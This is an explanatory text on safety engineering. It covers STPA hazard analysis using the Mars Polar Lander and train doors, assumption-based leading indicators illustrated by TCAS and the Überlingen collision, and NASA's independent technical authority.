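In the relevant part of the lander's diagram, the software controls the engines and can send the command "disable thrusters". Its feedback is the touchdown signal from the legs. A radar also measured altitude, but according to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, NASA's description of the landing plan, the lander would turn it off about 40 metres above the surface, the same height at which the software began to use the touchdown sensors. For the last 40 metres, then, the decision to stop the engines depended on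 the leg sensors.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Analysts then take each command in the diagram and ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

1. **The controller doesn't give the command.** The lander touches down and the software leaves the engines running.
2. **The controller gives the command.** The software disables the thrusters while the lander is still in the air.
3. **The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The software disables the thrusters, but some time after touchdown.
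4. **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** This doesn't apply to the lander, because "disable thrusters" is a single event. It would apply to braking, which has to continue until the aircraft is slow enough.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a correct command can still have the wrong timing or duration. They put commands of the wrong strength or direction in the second category, as when a computer brakes too gently or on only one side. But analysts still have to think of the situations in which each command would be dangerous, so they can miss dangers even if the categories are complete.

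The handbook requires each unsafe control action to have five parts. For the lander, they are:

- **Source:** the thruster controller
- **Type:** provides
- **Control action:** the "disable thrusters" command
- **Context:** while the lander is in the air
- **Link:** the hazard that the lander is falling too fast to survive touchdown

Beginners often replace the context with the outcome, as in "disables the thrusters, causing a crash". This leaves out when the command is dangerous, so analysts can't turn it into a rule. Others write a belief into the context, such as "when the software wrongly believes that the lander is on the ground". This is only one possible explanation, and including it at this stage discourages people from looking for others. According to the handbook, analysts should keep an unsafe control action even when a backup exists, because in the worst case the backup won't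 work either.

Step 3 tends to expose the assumption that a command will come only in the situations its designers had in mind. For the lander, the resulting rule is that the software must not disable the thrusters while the lander is in the air. The rule is worth writing down even though it seems obvious, because the software can't directly tell whether the lander is in the air, and somebody has to explain how it will follow the rule. The designers also had a reason to make shutdown easy to trigger. Leaving the engines on after touchdown was dangerous too, and the surest way to avoid that is to shut them down at the slightest sign of contact.

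### Context tables

Thomas's 2012 report gives a more formal way to find the contexts. He writes an unsafe control action as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the source, T is the type (provided or not provided), CA is the control action and C is the context. The combination is unsafe only if it causes one of the listed hazards. A context is a set of variables and their values, and the variables come from the wording of the hazards.

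His example is a computer that controls the doors of a train. There are three hazards: the doors close on someone in the doorway, they open when the train is not lined up with a station platform, or people can't get out in an emergency. For the command "open the doors", he uses three variables with two values each. The train is moving or stopped, there is an emergency or there isn't, and the train is aligned with a platform or it isn't. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. In some of them one variable makes no difference, so he can merge the eight into five rows:

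| Train | Emergency | Position | Is opening the doors hazardous? | Is opening them late hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes, on an assumption | Yes, on the same assumption |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Aligned | No | No |

A separate table covers not opening the doors. It needs a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway, because doors that have closed on a person have to open again. Its 16 contexts also merge into five rows.

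A footnote to the second row states the assumption that passengers can escape to the next car. Environment assumptions like this usually stay unstated, but Thomas had to write this one down to fill in the table for a moving train with an emergency on board. The other table lists keeping the doors closed on a moving train as not hazardous, whether or not there is an emergency. That entry seems to need the same assumption but has no footnote.

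The number of cases grows quickly. If a controller has k commands, and there are m variables with n₁, n₂, … nₘ possible values, the number of combinations to check is

2 × k × n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ

where the 2 stands for giving or not giving the command. The door controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. With all four variables, that makes 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 combinations, before anyone considers timing. Another command would add 32, but another two-valued variable would double the total. A controller with ten commands and ten two-valued variables has 20,480 combinations, and if each variable has three values, there are 1,180,980.

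A computer can generate the combinations, and Thomas describes the engineers' remaining work as trimming, since they only have to delete the ones that aren't hazardous. A computer can also check the results for conflicts. For every context, it tests whether

HP(H₁, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, S, CA, C)

which means that if giving the command causes some hazard, not giving it must not cause any. If the test fails, the controller has no safe option in that context, and the engineers have to change something else in the design.

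The trimming depends on judgment, as the third row of the table shows. Suppose there is an emergency while the train is stopped between stations. Opening the doors there is, word for word, the second hazard on Thomas's list, and keeping them closed is the third. A strict check would find a conflict, but the table classes opening them as not hazardous. Presumably Thomas judged that passengers are better off on the track than in a burning train, which is probably right in most places, though perhaps not on a bridge.

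The generated list is also complete only for the variables someone chose. The last row lists opening the doors as safe when the train has stopped at a platform. If the platform is on the left and the right-hand doors open, passengers could step onto the other track. No variable records which side the platform is on, so the computer would never generate that case.

### Step 4: causal scenarios

Analysts ask what could cause each unsafe control action. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received a bad instruction from another controller, or relied on a wrong model of the situation. Analysts also ask how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect. For example, the brakes may come on when the runway is too wet for them to slow the aircraft.

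False beliefs are especially useful for finding unstated assumptions. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft has landed but its computer does not brake, because it wrongly registers the aircraft as already stopped. When the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving. The designers had assumed that an aircraft has stopped if its wheels aren't turning, which is much like the false premise in the textbook version of the Warsaw accident.

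The usual mistake is to list factors, such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power", instead of writing a scenario that connects them. A list like that does little more than an FMEA, because it covers failures one at a time and can miss dangerous combinations.

Users told Thomas that finding unsafe control actions worked well, but building scenarios felt improvised. He has taught a more structured procedure since 2024, after several years of trials. It divides the scenarios for each unsafe control action into four classes, according to where in the loop things go wrong. For the lander, they are:

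| Class | What the analyst supposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the software disables the thrusters anyway. |
| 2. Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown input doesn't show it. |
| 3. Control path | The software doesn't send the command, but the engines receive it. |
| 4. Controlled process | The engines don't receive the command, but they stop anyway. |

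Each class has a version for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, which makes 16 patterns. An analyst fills in the names and gets the broad scenarios almost mechanically. Each unsafe control action gets four broad scenarios, one per class, so 200 unsafe control actions would produce 800.

The team looks for solutions to these scenarios before adding detail, since a good solution may make the detail unnecessary. If it doesn't, the team refines the scenarios and looks for solutions again. Each refinement has to consider both causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. For the controller class, the analyst stops at the edge of the controller, after naming the input that would explain its behaviour. The reasons for a bad input belong in the feedback class.

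The feedback class leads to the lander's false signal. Suppose the software receives a touchdown signal while the lander is in the air, and no sensor has failed. Something must have tripped a working sensor. Thomas's slides simplify the sensor to one that trips when vibration exceeds some level X, so if vibration exceeds X while the lander is in the air, the software will disable the thrusters. The analyst can then ask the engineers who know the hardware what could cause that much vibration in the air. Two possible answers are the legs unfolding and the jolt of the parachute opening. The unstated assumption was that a touchdown signal occurs only on the ground.

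The controller class exposes a different problem, which is that the software could shut down the engines if it had stored the false signal. That signal lasted only a moment, so by the time the lander was 40 metres up, its sensors may well have been correctly showing no contact. Thomas's solution is a rule that the software must not stop the engines without an active landing indication, and he says the real software had no such rule.

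The answer has been known since 2000, so these examples don't show that a team in 1998 would have found it. But some engineers did know about the false signals. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software was supposed to ignore them, but the requirement didn't describe them and the programmers didn't handle them properly. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that none of the test plans called for checking that the software could cope with brief false signals. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the requirements may have left the signals out because the software wasn't supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to spread out the processor's work. A structured question would have helped mainly because it would have gone to the people who already knew the answer.

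The possible fixes add assumptions of their own. If the software ignores very short signals, the designers are assuming that false signals are always shorter than real ones. Thomas also suggests using the radar as a second source, but the radar would then have to stay on below 40 metres.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) says the structured procedure takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. He also reports that it revealed overlooked scenarios in every trial.

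### What depends on the analyst

The structured procedure still relies on people who know the system. Thomas's simplest advice for refining a scenario is to ask the subject experts, which he says took less than 15 minutes per question on a real project. For more rigour, he offers a general model of a controller and lists of common causes, but the lists end in "etc.", and he calls a similar diagram of causes only a starting point. The team will answer even the right question incorrectly if nobody in the room knows that unfolding legs can trip a sensor.

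The diagram matters even more, because the later steps mostly examine what is in it. Some errors in it do little harm. Leveson and Thomas point out that if an analyst labels a command as feedback, the search for feedback problems will usually find the same scenarios. But a control structure shows commands and information and normally leaves out physical relationships, such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. The shaking that passed from the lander's legs to its sensors was neither a command nor intended feedback, so the diagram would not have had an arrow for it.

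The boundary is a matter of judgment too. A ferry operator that followed the handbook's advice would probably put its boats, ramps and crews inside the boundary and leave its customers' cars outside, because it has no control over their design. If its analysts included the drivers and cars in the diagram, with an arrow for "start the engine", the fourth class of scenario would include a driver trying to start a car that doesn't respond. They might then ask what could make that happen to many cars on the same crossing.

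## Turning accident scenarios into a list of assumptions to watch

STPA produces scenarios and constraints. To get a list of assumptions from them, someone has to write down what the design depends on to avoid each scenario. For the Mars lander, the scenario was a leg sensor tripping in the air, and the assumption was that the sensors trip only on the ground. Someone also has to keep checking the assumptions after the engineers have moved on to other projects.

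Leveson's 2015 paper on leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident, describes a way to do both. She looks for signs that a particular assumption behind a particular system has failed or become dangerously weak. She takes the idea of watching assumptions from ABP and uses STPA to find them. Companies have mostly looked for general indicators that would work at any plant, such as maintenance backlogs or counts of small leaks, and Leveson thinks decades of this have achieved little.

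Her main example is TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which most airliners carry as a last defence against midair collisions. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and calculates whether any of them will come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes two kinds of warning. At high altitude, a traffic advisory comes 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the pilots should look for the other aircraft without manoeuvring. A resolution advisory comes at 35 seconds and is an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers expected pilots to be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking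 air traffic control first.

### Six places to look

Leveson recorded the assumptions behind TCAS while helping to certify it. Numbers in the requirements were one clue to them. For example, TCAS has to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. A note beside this requirement states the assumption that traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the calculations in TCAS depend on this assumption, which covered only the period to about 2010.

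The hazard analysis and the design that came out of it offer six more places to look.

The first is the control structure. Three parties influence what a pilot does when another aircraft gets too close: TCAS, the air traffic controller, and the airline, which writes the procedures and trains the crew. The designers assumed that pilots would follow TCAS when the controller told them something different. They also saw no practical way at the time to send the advisory to the ground automatically, so they assumed that one pilot would carry it out while the other reported it by radio.

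Safety constraints are another source, because each one comes with the assumption that nothing will violate it. For example, TCAS must not interfere with ground radar or with other radio services on nearby frequencies, so the assumption is that such interference never happens. Writing this down is useful even though it seems obvious, because it gives operators something definite to look for. A single case of interference would show a flaw in the design or use of TCAS.

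Controls that engineers add to prevent a scenario depend on further assumptions. In one TCAS scenario, a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb or descend, distracts the pilot during takeoff. The designers therefore let pilots switch to a mode that shows only traffic advisories, assuming they would use it only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. A pilot who forgets to switch back will not get a resolution advisory when one is needed.

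Operating procedures usually exist because the design could not prevent some scenario. Under TCAS procedures, for example, pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they must return promptly and smoothly to their assigned path once the threat has passed. The assumption is that pilots follow these procedures on ordinary flights as well as in training.

Some expectations about human behaviour are never written into a procedure, often because they concern people outside the system. For example, TCAS depends on the other aircraft not making an abrupt move that defeats the escape manoeuvre. Leveson points out that new kinds of aircraft, such as unmanned ones, could make this assumption false.

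Finally, engineers often document a system's limitations, and each limitation implies an assumption about why it is acceptable. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, so somebody has to keep such aircraft out of the airspace. If a pilot runs the self-test in flight, TCAS can stop working for up to 20 seconds. The designers assumed that this would be rare, and it needs to be, because 20 seconds is more than half the time between a resolution advisory and the closest approach.

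### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

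Only one controller was in the control room, because his colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier. He had to keep moving to a second workstation with a different radio frequency to handle a delayed Airbus approaching a nearby airport. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend.

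The Boeing's crew descended. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller could not see either advisory and repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent by radio until 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller did not hear them. The aircraft collided 13 seconds after that report, killing all 71 people on board.

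Leveson lists three assumptions that had failed:

- **Two controllers would be on duty.** This had been false at night for years. According to the BFU, managers knew about the arrangement and tolerated it.
- **Airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS over the ground controller.** This had also been false for a long time, at least at the Tupolev's airline. Apparently nobody had the job of checking it, or whoever had the job was not doing it.
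- **Pilots would follow TCAS over the ground controller.** Nobody knows whether pilots had broken this rule before, because nobody had checked.

The training assumption would have been the easiest to check. A chapter of the Tupolev's flight manual dated December 1999 described obeying the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Anyone comparing that chapter with the designers' assumption could have found the conflict two and a half years before the accident.

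An ordinary compliance audit might not have found the problem, which was that the two airlines had different procedures and TCAS works properly only if both crews obey it. The FAA study notes that the investigators concluded both crews were following the procedures they had learned. An auditor who asked whether pilots followed their airline's procedures could therefore have passed both airlines.

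The international rules were also unclear. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, while another left pilots free to use their best judgment. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that this ambiguity had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow resolution advisories but also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority.

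Other assumptions failed that night. Maintenance had shut down the visual alert that would have warned the controller of the conflict. (Leveson says it was the audible alert, but the BFU found that the computer generated the audible alert 32 seconds before the collision and nobody in the room heard it.) The main telephone line was also down for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict on his screen, and he and his colleagues tried eleven times to warn Zurich without getting through.

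By 2002, the reason for relying on a radio call had weakened. TCAS equipment included an automatic link for sending resolution advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated it. A register that recorded why the designers had settled for a radio call might have prompted someone to ask whether the reason still applied.

Aviation authorities did check some assumptions about TCAS. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend", if an encounter was getting worse. The designers had based the reversal rules partly on assumptions and engineering judgment. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), monitoring by the FAA and its European counterpart, Eurocontrol, forced a re-evaluation and led to a proposal to change the rules.

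### Choosing which assumptions to watch

Any large system has more assumptions than people can watch. ABP keeps only those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning something plausible could make them fail. For TCAS, the assumption about airline training meets both criteria. The assumption that ground-based air traffic control will exist is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable over the next few years. The assumption that pilots return smoothly to their path is vulnerable, but an occasional clumsy return would not force a redesign.

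To judge which assumptions are vulnerable, planners first need a time limit, because any assumption could fail over a long enough period. They then list events that could plausibly happen within that limit. For the Army 21 study, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 people at RAND to imagine waking from a long sleep and to say what they would ask about the world. The team compared the changes suggested by these questions with its list of assumptions and carried four vulnerable assumptions forward.

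The team wanted events that could happen, whether or not anyone expected them to. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Army to leave, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although that would not have seemed the most plausible of the three.

If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues allow planners to cut it by risk, which they define roughly as an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it will fail. They advise against doing this early. They admit that it might have removed the disappearance of the threat in Europe from the list, which is a good argument against this method.

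Leveson uses the same test of vulnerability, asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. She then ranks the assumptions that could fail by the severity of the hazards their failure would lead to, and refuses to rank them by probability.

Her main reason is that the probabilities are often guesses. Nobody has a sound way to calculate how likely software is to issue an unsafe command, or how likely operators are to change their habits. Different groups assessing the same system have sometimes produced very different numbers. She also cites a report on five airliner accidents and one near-accident, each with a calculated probability of one in a billion or less. In several of these cases, engineers had used such calculations to justify leaving out specific protection. Five accidents with such low calculated probabilities are hard to explain by chance, even though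 accidents are a biased sample that leaves out the estimates that turned out to be right.

Another reason is that engineers in many projects assign a likelihood to each hazard before they have worked out how it could occur. People tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't think of a cause, so engineers who estimate first can rate a hazard as unlikely and then not look for its causes. Asking how an assumption could fail makes them look for causes first.

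Leveson argues that judging whether something is plausible leaves less room for error than estimating its likelihood, though she concedes that one can reasonably say "plausible" just means "likely enough". An engineer who has to choose between "possible" and "impossible" can make fewer mistakes than one who has to choose between one in a million and one in a billion, or between vague labels such as "remote" and "improbable". Putting an assumption on the list only prevents people from dismissing the hazard at the start and forgetting about it, and doesn't commit anyone to an expensive control.

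The reply is only partly convincing, because Leveson still relies on a judgment about likelihood. She leaves out a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible, because it has never happened and nothing has made it more likely. But her method does make a wrong judgment less harmful. Wrongly calling an assumption vulnerable wastes some time on checking it, while wrongly giving a hazard a tiny probability may leave people without protection. The drawback is a long list of assumptions to check, as with the hazards in STPA.

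### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

ABP offers three responses to a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that the assumption's vulnerability is changing. A shaping action is something an organization does now to control that vulnerability, usually by helping to keep the assumption true. A hedging action is something it does now to prepare for the assumption's failure.

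Dewar's example is a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Getting an unreliable car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and asking whether a neighbour could lend theirs is a hedging action. Hedging actions are usually harder to think of, because the planner has to imagine the assumption failing and then plan again from there.

A good signpost has to be hard to misread, and finding one for a political change can be difficult. Dewar and colleagues couldn't find any single event that would show conclusively that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. The oil company Shell did better in the early 1980s, when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high, and an opening of the Soviet Union to the West could have brought cheap Soviet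 gas into Europe. Shell's planners worked out which politicians and economists might lead such an opening. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

To decide which actions can wait, Dewar and colleagues first ask whether there will be a warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough to act on. If there will be no warning, they ask whether people could act quickly enough after the failure. If they couldn't, the organization should consider acting now. Traffic density grows over years, so recalculating the limits of TCAS can wait for a signpost. A crew that disobeys a resolution advisory leaves everyone else about half a minute to react, so the training has to come first.

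A hedge can also weaken what it backs up. TCAS is a hedge against mistakes by ground controllers, but an authority might provide less ground control because aircraft carry it. An ICAO rule that the BFU quotes forbids authorities from taking collision avoidance equipment into account when deciding whether an area needs air traffic services.

Leveson explains these ideas using control theory, the branch of engineering that STPA draws on. She treats shaping actions as feedforward control, which acts without waiting to measure a problem. One example is an interlock, a device that physically prevents two events from happening in the wrong order. She treats hedging actions as feedback control, in which someone measures what the system is doing and corrects it when it moves outside set limits. Her examples include audits of whether operators still follow the procedures.

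The translation is useful because it calls for engineers to build the monitoring into the system, but it changes the meaning of the terms. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car involves no measurement. Leveson also lists an evacuation plan as a shaping action, although under RAND's definition it would be a hedge because it does not prevent the emergency. Anyone working with both sets of documents needs to check which meaning a writer intends.

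She also distinguishes signposts from assumption checking. Engineers choose signposts during design, for changes they can foresee, and plan a response to each. A planned reduction in the vertical distance between aircraft would be a signpost for TCAS. Engineers check assumptions during operation to find changes that nobody planned, such as a control centre that has stopped using two controllers at night.

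### Three register entries

Leveson's format for recording a leading indicator has four fields: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it is false. The entries below use assumptions from her analysis of TCAS, but the checks, dates and actions are invented examples.

| Field | Traffic density | Traffic-advisory-only mode | Airline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Traffic never exceeds 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. | Pilots use this mode only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. | Every airline trains its pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if the controller says otherwise. |
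| **How checked** | The air traffic service uses radar records to find the highest density in its busiest areas. | Each airline's safety office searches flight data for any other use of the mode. | Inspectors from the aviation authority read each airline's manual and watch crews handle a conflict between TCAS and a controller in a simulator. |
| **When checked** | Every year, and before any change to routes or to the spacing between aircraft. | Every month, and after any change to cockpit checklists. | Before the airline first uses the airspace, then every year, and whenever the manual or the international rules change. |
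| **Action if false** | Limit traffic in the area, and recalculate the TCAS settings that depend on density. | Ask the crews why they used it. Then change the checklist or the training, or reduce unnecessary advisories if those were the reason. | Bar the airline from the airspace until it corrects the manual and retrains its crews. |

Each entry includes who does the checking, although the format has no separate field for this. Leveson says elsewhere in the paper that someone must be responsible, and Überlingen is a good reason to make it a fifth field. It also helps to set a warning threshold below the point of failure. If the air traffic service acts only when density reaches 0.3, the assumption has already failed. A warning at 0.25, for example, would leave time to recalculate.

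### Why registers go unused

Even an accurate register may not prevent an accident. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, auditors found that many of the plant's safety devices did not work, including alarms and the equipment for neutralizing escaping gas. They also identified most of the practices that later led directly to the release. Union Carbide did not make sure these problems were fixed. A year before the disaster, a similar accident at the plant killed one person, and the company did nothing about the hazardous operation. More monitoring would probably not have helped, because the company already had the information and no one had to act on it.

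Before NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month, but according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the loss or to show that the program was becoming more dangerous. An organization that collects metrics in the hope that some will be useful may not know what a change in any of them means. Leveson therefore wants every indicator to be traceable to an assumption, so that anyone who sees the indicator change knows which assumption may no longer hold.

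A finding can also fail to reach the people who need it. The shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals at each joint, and engineers assumed the seals would not both fail from the same cause. Tests disproved this years before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, but nobody updated the database at the NASA centre where the launch decision was made.

Even people who receive a warning may explain it away. Psychologists use the term defensive avoidance for people's tendency to rationalize, or avoid thinking about, a subject that is stressful or conflicts with their other goals. A manager under pressure to keep a schedule, for example, has a strong motive to decide that an indicator is unreliable. Leveson recommends agreeing on the action before the assumption fails, when nobody is under that pressure, and considering giving the monitoring to an independent group. This seems sensible, but she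 offers no evidence of how well it works, and a manager could probably rationalize postponing the agreed action too.

Leveson argues that the work of recording and checking assumptions is manageable, because engineers already think about most of them and only need to write them down. Many need no continual checking, either because the design enforces them or because they can fail only after a particular change. She and her colleagues found 250 risks when they analysed a new safety structure for NASA, but shaping and hedging actions could handle most of them. She also says that documenting the TCAS assumptions did not take unreasonable effort, but acknowledges that this is anecdotal.

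A trial at a drinking water plant gives a better idea of what an organization will accept. Researchers used an extension of STPA to find 43 warning signs, six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety management system, which is a real improvement, but they left out many others.

The effort of a check is hardest to justify when the person who would have to do it is not the one who would benefit. Reading the Tupolev's manual would have taken an afternoon, but the people with the most reason to read it included the Boeing's pilots and their employer, who had no authority over another country's airline.

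## Including organizations, regulators and the public in the analysis

No organization had the job of comparing the Tupolev's flight manual with the TCAS designers' assumptions. Analysts can put organizations in the same diagram as the machines to find gaps like this before an accident.

A regulator, for example, has responsibilities, gives commands, gets feedback, and acts on beliefs about the companies it oversees. The arrows to and from it in a diagram show only that someone can act or report, so the system's safety usually also depends on the assumption that they will.

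Suppose a private company runs car ferries. An analyst might draw these controllers above the boats and find at least one assumption behind each:

| Controller | Command | Feedback | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Pay for a repair | Defect reports from crews | Crews report a defect even if the repair will cancel their crossing. |
| Regulator | Keep a boat in port | Inspections | Inspectors see the boats as they are on an ordinary day. |
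| Insurer | Raise the premium | Claims and surveys | The company can't switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions. |
| Courts | Order compensation | Lawsuits | Injured passengers can find out what happened and afford to sue. |
| Passengers | Travel another way | News and experience | There is another way across, and passengers can tell which boats are dangerous. |

Courts and insurers also tend to act late. A court usually orders compensation after someone has been hurt, so courts make the next crossing safer only if managers expect to be sued and change something beforehand.

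Leveson and Thomas start an organizational analysis with interviews, because the organization usually exists already and the analysts need to know why it isn't meeting its goals. They turn the answers into requirements, draw the control structure, and trace each requirement to whoever is supposed to meet it. Their worked example is a generic engineering company, since the results from their real clients are confidential. One requirement is that technical decisions be independent of schedule and business strategy. They trace this requirement to project and program managers, who have a reason to neglect it because they are also responsible for the schedule.

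### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA had the same problem when it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The shuttle program manager was responsible for the budget and schedule, and could also approve waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical requirement. The board that investigated the accident called for an independent authority to take over the requirements and all waivers to them. According to SpaceNews, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called this one of the board's most difficult organizational recommendations.

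NASA had tried something similar in the early 1960s with an office for reliability and quality, but the human spaceflight program paid for the office. By 1963 it had disappeared from the organization charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB Report*.

The new authority belonged to NASA's chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to named experts called warrant holders. The warrant holders did not report to program managers and were funded separately. If they disagreed with a program manager about safety, either side could take the dispute to headquarters.

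Leveson uses this authority to show how STPA works on management. The hazard is poor engineering and management decision-making that leads to the loss of a shuttle or serious injury to its crew. "Poor" is no more precise here than "unsafe", a word the STPA handbook tells analysts to keep out of hazards, so the safety constraints have to define it:

- NASA must set, enforce and maintain state-of-the-art safety standards.
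- Technical decisions about safety must be independent of cost and schedule.
- The people making those decisions must have correct, complete and current information.
- Final decisions must openly consider both safety and the needs of the program.
- NASA must assess how well it makes these decisions, and improve.

The chief engineer can enforce the first constraint in several ways, including writing and maintaining the standards, approving each project's technical requirements, and approving changes and waivers. Leveson lists four ways that writing and maintaining the standards could go wrong, and three ways that approving waivers could, a job the chief engineer delegates to a warrant holder.

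The table below gives her seven unsafe control actions in shortened form, with the assumptions that follow from them. The indicator for slow reviews is hers, and the other six are invented examples.

| Unsafe control action | Assumption | Indicator that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The chief engineer doesn't create a standard. | Every known hazard has a standard that covers it. | The hazard analysis lists hazards with no matching standard. |
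| The standard is inadequate. | Hardware that meets the standard is safe enough. | Hardware that met its standard behaves dangerously in a test or in flight. |
| Standards erode under outside pressure. | The chief engineer can refuse to weaken a standard. | Most changes over the past year loosened a standard. |
| Standards stay the same while conditions change. | The standards fit the current vehicle and its current use. | Engineers modify the vehicle and nobody reviews the standard. |
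| The warrant holder approves an unsafe waiver. | Warrant holders understand the risks they are accepting. | Investigators trace a problem to a requirement that somebody waived. |
| Waivers become routine. | Warrant holders check each design before approving it. | Projects keep renewing the same waivers, and warrant holders almost never refuse one. |
| Reviews take so long that engineers work around them. | Engineers get an answer soon enough to keep asking. | The average review takes longer than it used to. |

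Leveson says that all three of the waiver problems contributed to the loss of *Columbia*.

Some of these indicators can mislead on their own. Reviews might get faster because the warrant holders have become more efficient, or because they have stopped reading the designs. If reviews speed up while refusals fall to zero, the second explanation becomes more likely. A shrinking queue could also mean that engineers have given up asking.

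The entry about eroding standards shows a difficulty with using STPA on institutions. Under the handbook, an unsafe control action should name a specific command in a specific context, but erosion is a trend. An analyst could instead write that the chief engineer approves a weaker standard while the hazard it covers still exists. That makes each approval easier to judge, but someone also has to review the approvals together, because ten small changes might each look reasonable and together could remove most of the protection.

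### What happened to the authority

The original arrangement lasted only a year or two. O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, kept the principle of separate technical authority but moved that authority into the engineering departments of NASA's regional centers. Lead engineers still answered ultimately to the chief engineer, but through their own center's management.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, accepted this change, but its *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) describes mixed results. Headquarters understood the new system well. The Glenn center understood its purpose and was putting it into practice. At Dryden, the panel found uncertainty about how to do so but no opposition. The panel thought the work was going too slowly overall and warned that a change in NASA's leadership could slow it further or stop it.

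The same report has evidence that one of the assumptions in the table was already failing. NASA's requirements for vehicles that carry people dated from 2005 and were due to expire in 2010, but in 2007 its safety staff acknowledged that parts of them were out of date. The program to replace the shuttle had drawn up designs and signed contracts for major components before NASA had agreed on a complete set of these requirements.

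Technical authority still exists at NASA. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, an engineer who holds it on a project gets separate funding, sits on the project's review boards, and has a performance appraisal signed by the center's engineering management. These are sensible protections against a project manager who controls an engineer's pay, but they would help less if the center's own management pressured the engineer, for instance because the center needed the project's work.

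The panel was still worried almost two decades later. It said technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel saw staff losses, uncertain budgets and changes of leadership as threats to effective oversight. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts were about to leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960.

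These reviews show that the authority depended on conditions outside the chief engineer's control, but not whether it made flights safer. Leveson's seven unsafe control actions don't cover those conditions. An analyst could add the assumption that the next administrator will keep the authority, with a change of administrator as its signpost.

Independence can last longer than this. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which protects submarines from flooding, has an independent technical authority. Leveson and Thomas say that for more than 50 years this authority has been extremely effective at preventing the accidents the program covers. But they also say that independence tends to fade, and they recommend indicators to detect when it does.

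An organization chart can list a program that no longer does the work its name describes. NASA set up a strong system safety program after the Apollo fire of 1967. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld report in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that by the time of the *Columbia* accident, the program still had its name, but most of its important functions had disappeared or gone to contractors. An analyst who drew the diagram from the chart would have included arrows for functions the program no longer performed.

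### When two controllers share a job

When two people or groups control the same process, each may assume the other is handling a problem, so nobody handles it. Two controllers may also give conflicting commands, as the air traffic controller and TCAS did at Überlingen. Leveson recommends recording how the designers expected the controllers to coordinate, and then checking whether they coordinate that way.

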